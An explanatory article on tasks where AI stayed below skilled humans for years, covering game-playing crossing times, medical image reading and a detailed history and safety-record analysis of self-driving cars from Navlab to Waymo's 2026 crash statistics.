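# Domains where AI stalled below top human skill for years

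## What counts as a stall

Artificial intelligence (AI) went from weak to superhuman at some tasks within a few years. At others, early demonstrations were impressive, but the systems then stayed below skilled people for many years, sometimes decades. Self-driving cars are the best-known slow case. Other slow cases are robotic manipulation (picking up and handling objects), radiology (reading medical scans) and ARC, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on coloured grids.

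Such comparisons use the human skill range, the span of performance on a task from a beginner to the best human specialists. The range is clearest in chess, where players have Elo ratings that rise with wins and fall with losses. A beginner is rated about 800 and the highest human rating on record is 2882, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the pace of AI progress. Few other tasks have such a clear measure, but the gaps between people can be just as wide. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

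Forecasters want to know how long AI takes to cross this range because that is how long people have to adjust. Employers, workers and regulators would have years with useful but second-rate machines if the crossing were slow, and almost no such time if it were fast. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Katja Grace of AI Impacts said in episode 10 of the podcast AXRP (2021) that if a fast one is likely, people may need to prepare beforehand for anything they want to happen after it.

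### The expectation of a rapid crossing

One influential view is that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the best-known illustration in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. He draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end, and the line continues far to the right of any human. He reasons that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, so their brain designs are very close. Others have extended this reasoning to engineering. They argue that if the two minds are so alike, a developer who can build the lesser one can very nearly build the greater one, so AI will pass through the human range almost before anyone notices.

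Some people still predict that AI will move quickly through the range of human skill. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, criticized the argument from similar brains with an analogy. A yard holds many rocket cars of one design. Some are very fast, and some barely crawl because of a broken fuel tank. Meanwhile, an amateur has just built a car that moves at two miles per hour. A broken rocket car needs only an afternoon of repairs to become fast because nearly all the design work is done, while the amateur, who has done none of that work, may be two centuries from rocket speed. Human minds may vary as the rocket cars do. Harmful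 mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to design a better brain.

The main question is whether a weak AI is more like a damaged genius or a crude first machine. Grace's analogy removes one reason to expect fast progress without giving any reason to expect it to be slow. The historical record is a better guide to whether progress will be slow.

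### How long the crossings took

AI Impacts timed several crossings, counting from the year in which a program first performed at the level of a beginner to the year in which one matched the best humans, or the strongest humans for whom it had data. AI Impacts (2020) gives these durations:

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
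| StarCraft (a video game of strategy) | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | over 30 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 50 years |

Slow crossings are common, at least in games. Four of the five crossings took two decades or more, and poker took nearly as long. The independent project *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years in limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, from Loki, a 1997 program that played better than average, to Cepheus, which its developers presented in 2015 as unbeatable. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, Grace (2015) knew of fewer clear cases in which AI needed only years, and the most salient of those were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic.

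Image classification is the exception, because programs took three years to go from beating beginners to beating a practised annotator. The test uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and allows five guesses for each picture. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task, and their median error rate of 19% is the beginner's mark. AlexNet was the first program to beat it, with 15.3% in 2012. The upper mark is the 5.1% error rate of one annotator who had practised on the categories, which a network beat in 2015 with 4.5%. Before 2012, researchers had worked on image classification for at least 14 years without reaching even the beginner's mark. The upper mark may also be low, since people don't compete at labelling pictures and nobody knows what a champion would score.

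Language models have since passed expert level quickly in several domains. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems passed documented expert baselines between 2023 and 2026 in graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software-engineering benchmarks and structured diagnostic reasoning. These are bounded tasks with clear specifications and answers that a marker can score. Margondai and colleagues still judge people to have a decisive advantage in reliability over long tasks and in novel problems.

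*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) uses benchmark results to place people and models on one scale of technical and scientific ability. Skilled generalists, who have an advanced education in some other field, score 1.54, just below the model Claude 3 Opus. Experts in the field score 2.54, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out about a year after Claude 3 Opus. The top human performers score 4.53, while GPT-5, the strongest model then in the database, scores 2.81. On this scale, AI rose about one point in about a year, from generalist to expert level, but was still 1.72 points below the top performers.

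### Three dates, all open to dispute

A stall is a period of years in which the best AI system performs part of a task convincingly but stays below skilled humans on the whole task. Three dates describe it:

- the first convincing demonstration
- parity with ordinary skilled people on the whole task
- parity with the best people

A stall begins with the demonstration and ends when the system matches ordinary skilled people. The later climb to matching the best people is not part of the stall, and a system may already be very useful during it. Progress may be steady throughout a stall and still leave the system below ordinary skill for years.

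Draughts shows how the date of a first demonstration can mislead. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his draughts program on television in 1956, and in 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team later solved draughts, analysed that game in a book excerpted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey was not a recognised master. He turned a drawn position into a losing one with an elementary mistake, then failed to take advantage when the program blundered. He won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship.

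Researchers concluded from a single game that draughts was solved, moved on to chess and largely ignored draughts for more than 25 years. Schaeffer recalls asking a Canadian funding official in 1992 why his application had failed, and the official first asked whether Samuel hadn't solved draughts thirty years earlier. Some of the long crossing time for draughts was therefore due to neglect rather than the difficulty of the game.

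The same mistake of treating a part as the whole can occur with any job that needs several skills, because AI does not acquire them all at once. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that by the time a machine had every human skill, it would be far better than people at many of them, as computers already were at arithmetic. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates separate dates for separate abilities, with AI reaching the level of a skilled generalist in agentic work (carrying out tasks over many steps) around the summer of 2026. It places models above average people but below experts in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Four of the ten runs of its statistical model shift such dates by anywhere from a few months to years.

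The date when AI reaches parity with ordinary skilled people depends on which people it is compared with. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares AI with professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who have about five years of relevant experience on average. Comparing AI with students, or with the leading engineers in each field, would give a different date. For some tasks, there are few comparisons with ordinary skilled people. Developers of poker programs, for example, tested them almost exclusively against professionals and other programs.

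In eye screening, both the comparison and the setting matter. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye from high blood sugar, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson used the average of 14 ophthalmologists as the human benchmark. They had a sensitivity of 82% (the share of diseased cases they caught) and a specificity of 95% (the share of healthy cases they cleared). The first algorithm Johnson found, from 1996, scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it caught more disease than the doctors but raised more false alarms. In late 2016 Google's algorithm reached 97.5% and 93.4%, on a par with the eight ophthalmologists in Google's comparison. Johnson puts the time to parity at about ten years, although the two algorithms are twenty years apart.

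These studies compared algorithms with individual doctors and used the pooled opinion of a panel of several experts as the correct answer. No algorithm could have beaten the panel under that rule, because any disagreement with the panel counted as an error.

A good score in one study also does not establish how a system will perform in clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans at two US Veterans Affairs centres. The algorithms' sensitivities ranged from about 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders. The publication did not name the algorithms, so the result cannot be held against any particular product. But it shows how much performance can vary on one set of images from actual patients, and why AI may reach parity in a published test well before it does in clinical use.

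The date when AI matched the best humans can be hard to fix, because one match does not establish who is stronger overall. The computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, in 1997, but AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the highest computer rating (2902) exceeded the highest human one (Kasparov's 2851). In draughts, the program Chinook took the title from Marion Tinsley in 1994, when illness forced him to withdraw after six draws. Chinook's developers at the University of Alberta date its clear superiority over every human to 1996. The early end of the range can be just as uncertain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the first Go programs, which had no ratings because they did not play in tournaments.

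StarCraft combines several of these problems. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, counts from programs for the original 1998 game to a win at its sequel, StarCraft II. In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI firm DeepMind, beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. MaNa had finished around 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the win put AlphaStar only at a high professional level.

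The program also did not have to do everything a human player does. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, explains that it received information from the whole map at once, while a human player has to move a camera to see different parts. It gave commands directly, without a mouse. In combat it sometimes averaged more than 500 actions per minute for over five seconds, with perfect accuracy, while the professionals in Korzekwa's sample mostly peaked at 200 to 350. DeepMind then trained a version with a camera restriction similar to a human's, and MaNa beat it, though it had trained for only half as long. By the autumn of 2019, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of some 90,000 European players but still could not beat the very best.

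### Two kinds of stall, and four cases

In a capability stall, no existing system can do the whole task as well as skilled humans, even under test conditions. In a deployment stall, a capable system exists, but law, cost, liability, trust or workflow keeps it out of use. The two can look alike because people keep doing the work in both cases. Only a fair test of the whole task can tell them apart.

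Driving, robotic manipulation, radiology and ARC make a useful set because the likely obstacles differ. A driverless car has to be reliable around other road users because even a rare mistake can kill. A robot hand has to cope with friction, weight and contact, and no collection of recorded hand movements compares with the text on the internet. Radiologists work with digital images, which suit computers well, but their profession is regulated and involves duties beyond reading scans. ARC involves no physical machinery, regulation or danger, so slow progress there is hard to blame on anything except the systems' abilities and researchers' effort.

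Cases picked because AI progress was slow cannot show how common slow progress is. AI Impacts' timings cannot show this either. The cases in its *Range of human performance* are nearly all games, and the group itself warns that board games may be unusual. AI's crossing of the human range also gets a duration only once it is complete, so the table has no duration for manipulation, where AI Impacts placed robots in the "fumbling and slow" part of that range. Leaving out unfinished cases makes progress look faster than it was. To estimate how often AI stalls, someone would have to list tasks before knowing how AI would do at them, and then follow every one.

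## Self-driving cars from the first demonstrations to driverless service, 1986 to 2020

Driving is an example of a long stall. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built its first computer-controlled van, Navlab 1, in 1986. By 1995 experimental cars in the United States and Germany could steer themselves for most of a long motorway trip. But Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, did not open rides with no driver to the general public until October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area in Arizona.

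### How a self-driving car works

Developers divide the work in different ways, but most modern systems repeat six steps many times a second:

1. Sensing: cameras record shapes and colours, radar measures distance and speed, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses.
2. Mapping: the car matches its sensor readings to a detailed stored map, which gives its exact position and the layout of the lanes and junctions ahead.
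3. Detection: software finds the objects around the car, sorts them into types such as pedestrian, cyclist or lorry, and tracks each one from moment to moment.
4. Prediction: for each road user, the software estimates where it may go over the next few seconds.
5. Planning: the software chooses a path and speed that avoid the other road users, obey traffic law and make progress.
6. Control: the software turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

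Errors carry forward from one step to the next. If the software mistakes a person for a fixed object, it will predict no movement and therefore won't brake.

Higher speed makes every step harder because the car has to detect hazards from farther away. Stopping distance is roughly *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 15 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 75 metres from 65 mph.

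A driverless car also has to handle its own failures, since nobody aboard can take over. Waymo's (2020) account of how it judges safety describes duplicate steering and braking systems and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails.

### Motorway driving, 1986 to 1995

Navlab 1 was a Chevrolet van filled with computers, with a top speed of about 20 mph in the late 1980s. ALVINN, one of the programs that steered it, was a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained on pictures of roads paired with the correct steering angles. It drove the van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace.

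Pomerleau abandoned ALVINN in early 1995 because he doubted that it could ever handle all roads, weather and light (Crowe and Jochem, 2015, *Back to the Future*). Its successor, RALPH, found the lane from markings, kerbs, oil spots and ruts in snow, and turned the steering wheel with an electric motor. In July 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, then a doctoral student, took RALPH from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a Pontiac minivan. The computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The whole system cost less than $20,000.

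That percentage covers steering only. The two researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *No Hands Across America!*. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) explains that they also had to take the wheel on newly paved roads without lane markings and when low sun or shadows interfered with the camera. The minivan had no road map and used satellite positioning only to measure its speed.

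Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich automated speed as well as steering in VaMP, a Mercedes sedan. *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (Dickmanns, 2015) describes a demonstration near Paris in autumn 1994, when VaMP and a twin car drove in ordinary three-lane traffic at up to 130 km/h with guests aboard. VaMP tracked up to five other vehicles at once. It could propose a lane change, but carried it out only after the safety driver had checked the road and switched on the indicator. Once, as VaMP was pulling out to pass a bus, the bus pulled out too. VaMP eased off the throttle, followed the bus into the middle lane, proposed a second lane change and then overtook.

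In 1995 VaMP drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark. It covered more than 1,600 km by itself, about 95% of the distance the team attempted, and its longest uninterrupted stretch was close to 160 km. It mostly stayed within 20 cm of the lane centre, which Dickmanns considers at least as accurate as a typical human driver. According to *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a Dyna-Vision page about the team's work, the safety driver triggered each of the more than 400 lane changes because the new computers did not monitor the road behind. The driver also had to spot distant obstacles at the top speed of 180 km/h.

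A human repeatedly had to take over from VaMP at roadworks and drive until they ended. In Germany, yellow lane markings at roadworks overrule the white ones, and VaMP's black-and-white cameras could not distinguish the two colours. The Munich group had also worked on recognising people in motion, but its computers were too slow to run the programs in real time.

The share of distance driven overstates how close the cars of 1995 were to driving without a person. VaMP needed a person for 5% of its trip, which came to more than 80 km. Both cars also drove on motorways, where they avoided most of what makes town driving hard, such as traffic lights, crossing traffic and pedestrians.

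### The desert races and the Urban Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried to speed up progress with a prize. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours with nobody aboard. The desert had rough ground and obstacles but none of the traffic that VaMP had faced.

Fifteen teams qualified for DARPA's 2004 Grand Challenge, two withdrew before the start, and no vehicle got farther than 7.4 miles. According to the agency's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), one vehicle got stuck on a football-sized rock, one flipped over at its first right-angle turn, and another stopped on a steep hill because it did not apply enough throttle. Several failed in the starting area.

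Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon, went farthest. It was six inches off on a sharp bend and got stuck, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*. People had done part of its planning. Scientific American reported that before the start, 14 "route editors" went over every metre of the course in satellite images, aerial photographs and terrain models to set Sandstorm's speeds and directions.

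DARPA repeated the race in October 2005 with a $2 million prize. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, and Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Watzman, writing for Carnegie Mellon, reports that Stanley averaged 19.1 mph and that two Carnegie Mellon vehicles finished within about 21 minutes of it. The best vehicle 19 months earlier had covered only about 5% of a similar desert course.

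The next contest, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base in California. Vehicles had to drive about 60 miles among human-driven cars in under six hours, while obeying traffic rules, taking turns at junctions, merging and parking. Six of the eleven finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. The contest was far closer to ordinary driving than the desert races, but DARPA left out pedestrians and traffic lights.

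Driving a taxi in town is harder than winning either of the two desert races, where the course had one route and a fixed set of obstacles and a team could win by finishing once. A taxi has to finish nearly every trip, among people who may do something unexpected. The races were therefore weak evidence that town driving would be solved within a couple of years.

### Google's project and the effect of deep learning

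Google started its self-driving project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and recruited Chris Urmson from the team behind Boss. Its early tests used systems that relied on a person to step in when safety required it. According to Waymo, those tests convinced the company to aim for Level 4 instead. A Level 4 car does all the driving within its operational design domain (the places, speeds, weather and road types it is designed for) and never relies on a person to take over.

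In 2014 and 2015 the project built 61 low-speed cars that could run without a steering wheel or pedals. It made its first trip on public roads without a human driver in Austin, Texas, in 2015. The project became the company Waymo in 2016 and began carrying passengers around Phoenix in 2017, at first with an operator at the wheel.

Other groups were driving on public roads by then. WUSF (2013), a Florida public broadcaster, described a ride in Carnegie Mellon's latest car, with an engineer in the driver's seat who wasn't touching the wheel. The car stopped at a stop sign and a red light, and waited in a turning lane for a green arrow. But it braked late and accelerated hard, and the engineer said it was difficult to reproduce a human touch on the pedals.

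Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, brought its largest gains in detection. Programmers of earlier systems had mostly chosen by hand which visual features to look for. Dickmanns reports that the best sign of another vehicle in VaMP's images was the dark area underneath it, and that the system worked only in favourable light. After AlexNet's success in 2012, developers turned to networks that learned their own features from large sets of labelled images. These networks were much better at recognising pedestrians and cyclists in varied poses and light, or when partly hidden. Later in the decade, developers also trained networks to predict where other road users would go. Mapping and control depended more on established engineering.

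Even with better detection, it was still unclear how to establish that a car was safe. Engineers can write exact requirements for a brake and test it against them, but driving software must handle what Waymo calls "an infinitely variable set of inputs". These include the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to determine whether a system is reliable.

### Forecasts and what happened

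Companies announced dates throughout this period:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Pomerleau, Carnegie Mellon | 1995 | Fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public after 25 years, in one area |
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo took passengers from 2017, mostly with an operator aboard |
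| Nissan | August 2013 | Self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | Nissan had none on sale in 2020 |
| Ford | August 2016 | A ride-hailing fleet without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford never launched it and stopped funding its partner Argo AI in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive by then |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch in July 2019 |
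| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had no driverless taxis in service in 2020 |

Brin's forecast was the most accurate of the company forecasts, if a ride with an operator aboard counts. Pomerleau's second forecast was more accurate than his first. In 2015 he told Carnegie Mellon University that commercially available autonomous vehicles were probably five or ten years away, and the Phoenix service opened to the public five years later.

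The carmakers had investors and customers to impress, so their dates were not neutral estimates. They were also promising different products. A car for sale has to work almost anywhere its owner wants to go, while a taxi company can choose the streets, speeds and weather in which its cars drive. The first driverless service for the public was a taxi service with such limits.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

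On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 43 mph, the car was then more than 100 metres from her, and on the braking assumptions used earlier it could have stopped in less than 40. But the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.

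The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to avoid emergency stops for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, took the wheel only an instant before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

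The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of safeguards against complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people supervise a machine that seldom fails. It listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the other contributing factors. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash and agreed in December 2020 to sell the self-driving unit.

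Since the 1990s, human backup drivers had allowed developers to test unfinished self-driving cars on public roads. The crash exposed a weakness in relying on them: as the system improves, they have less to do and find it harder to stay alert.

### How Waymo decided it was ready

Waymo published two papers about its own work in October 2020, the month it opened its driverless service to the public. One describes the company's methods, and the other gives its safety record around Phoenix.

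There was no accepted test of whether a car was ready to drive without a human. Waymo considered a licence test too easy because it covers only basic skills in normal traffic. Showing that a car never gets drunk or drowsy was not enough, since that compares it only with people at their worst. Waymo based its benchmark on a "nominal safe driver" and adjusted it to the kind of roads where the cars would run.

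Its engineers then looked for possible causes of accidents and designed safeguards against them. They ran the driving software through thousands of simulated emergencies and compared it with a model of a human driver's reaction time, braking and steering. They also estimated how the software would perform in service by replaying old driving logs and by sending out cars with operators who could take over.

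When a human driver takes over, no one sees what the car would have done by itself, so Waymo simulated it. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) ran the same version of the software from the moment of the takeover and checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with any other road user's recorded position. If so, they replaced that road user's recorded movement with a modelled reaction, such as braking after a delay. If the two still collided, the team estimated the severity of the collision from the speed and angle of impact. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact.

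The data cover 6.1 million miles with operators in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car:

| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Minor injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Minor injury possible, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
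| Severe or life-threatening injury expected | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Waymo's cars had about one contact per 130,000 miles. Only one contact happened in driverless operation, when another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car. The cars never left the road or hit a fixed object, even in simulation. Such crashes, together with rollovers, cause 27% of deaths on comparable US roads. In nearly all the contacts, including all eight that involved airbags, another road user had broken a rule or made an error.

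However, fault is a narrow measure of skill, because good drivers also avoid many collisions that would have been someone else's fault. A car that brakes or stops unexpectedly can make others more likely to hit it. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that in all three cases where a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a Waymo car, the car had just stopped in a way the other person may not have expected. The simulated results also depend on how the modelled humans react, since a slower reaction could turn a near miss into a crash.

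According to Schwall and colleagues, 6.1 million miles is enough to reveal moderate to large differences in minor collisions but not enough to support meaningful conclusions about how often severe ones occur. Waymo relied on simulation and closed-course tests to assess severe collisions, the most important risk.

Waymo therefore relied on judgement for the final decision. Before each launch, it set limits on the predicted rates of various events, giving the most weight to severe ones, and engineers and safety staff then considered all the evidence together. Issues that needed senior attention went to a board of executives. The standard was the absence of "unreasonable risk", which did not require proof that the cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo kept the specific test scenarios and metrics secret, so outsiders could not check how strict they were.

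Waymo also limited risk by starting with a small service. In early 2020 it provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, of which 5% to 10% were driverless. The driverless cars kept to roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less and did not run in heavy rain or dust storms. Remote staff could respond to a car's requests for help with a confusing scene or instruct it to pull over, but they could not steer it.

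The public opening in October 2020 ended the need for a person at the wheel, but only inside that domain. Whether it also ended the stall depends on how the cars compare with ordinary skilled drivers, and that comparison requires the far larger crash records collected since then.

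## How driverless cars compare with human drivers now

On ordinary streets in the cities where it operates, Waymo crashes much less often than human drivers. The stall has ended for that part of driving, but not for driving as a whole. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into roadworks on freeways (US motorways), until California banned them from its freeways. Driverless services also still cover only a small part of the places and weather in which people drive.

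### How to compare crash rates

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. For driverless cars, researchers use only miles driven with no human driver or safety operator in the vehicle (rider-only miles), because an operator might have prevented a crash. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report their self-driving cars' crashes. It does not require them to report mileage, but Waymo publishes its own.

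The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo uses the figures for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. It weights each area by how much its own cars drive there, because crash rates vary greatly by area. On this basis, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

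NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the human rate from police records by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

The comparison also has to count crashes the same way for human drivers and Waymo. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human record, while a collision between a human driver and a Waymo car adds only one to Waymo's. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a benchmark that counted each crash once would make people seem almost twice as safe as they are.

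Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report minor scrapes that a private driver would never mention to the police, and they are still more likely than private drivers to report every crash they are required to. Waymo's main comparisons therefore use more serious outcomes: any injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. Waymo still cannot adjust for time of day, which matters because people crash more often late at night, since official mileage figures are annual averages.

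### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. It reports these rates per million miles on surface streets, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

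These rates imply that Waymo had about 180 injury crashes where average human drivers would have had about 1,020. Even without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The figure for serious injuries is less precise because it is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists a case as unknown if it cannot get the report. Waymo's cars have still driven far too few miles to establish a rate for deaths alone.

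Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93. The gain was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, which caused injuries in 88 cases, compared with 169 expected. These collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a driver has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

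### What other studies found

Waymo produced these figures itself, but it identifies the federal report behind each crash, so others can repeat the calculation. In 2025 its researchers published an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The reviewers assessed the method but did not collect the data again.

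Insurance claims provide a measure that does not depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. It had 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment. Liability depends on fault, so these figures largely leave out crashes that other people caused.

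The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made a more independent check, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To make the two sets of records comparable, its researchers removed from the companies' total any crash that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They kept only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes that happened with the automation engaged between 2021 and 2024.

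Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost the same reduction that Waymo reports. Many people don't report crashes even when they should, so the comparison probably understates the human crash rate and is slightly unfair to Waymo.

The IIHS results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The IIHS city figures include crashes that only damaged property and cover an earlier period, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap shows how much Waymo's advantage can depend on which crashes researchers count.

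*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The comparison could therefore include every company that files federal reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than human drivers. From 2021 to 2024, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead.

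Abrupt braking by driverless cars could produce the same imbalance. Jang found no sign of this in one check, where driverless cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. That does not rule out hard braking by a car that is still moving.

Jang used a language model to sort the written crash descriptions by crash type, and its classifications matched the reports' coded fields 74% of the time. The companies write these descriptions, and the model's classifications tended to follow their framing. Vehicle damage records showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only 7 of them. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the coded fields.

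Empty cars also affect the injury figures, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of crashed driverless cars had no passenger. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars overall, 44% of those with a passenger aboard and 66% of those involving human drivers. If always carrying a passenger raised Waymo's injury crashes in the same proportion, from 28 to 44, its 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. This estimate is rough because Jang's sample covers several companies and earlier years, but it leaves a large advantage that empty cars do not explain.

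### The average driver and the attentive driver

These benchmarks cover all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. An ordinary skilled driver who is sober and alert crashes less often than that average. To match Waymo, such a driver would have to be 5.6 times as safe as the average driver by Waymo's reported rate of injury crashes, or about three times as safe by the IIHS figure for all police-reportable crashes.

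Nobody knows the crash rate of attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles people drive while sober and alert. Waymo therefore uses a computer model, called NIEON, of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The model estimates when such a driver would notice a danger and how they would then brake or steer.

In 2022 Waymo published a comparison of its own software with a model of a human driver who always watches the road. It tested both in simulations of a small set of fatal crashes from Arizona, putting each in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The model is a demanding standard for attention, since no real person is always that attentive. However, Waymo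 built both the model and the software.

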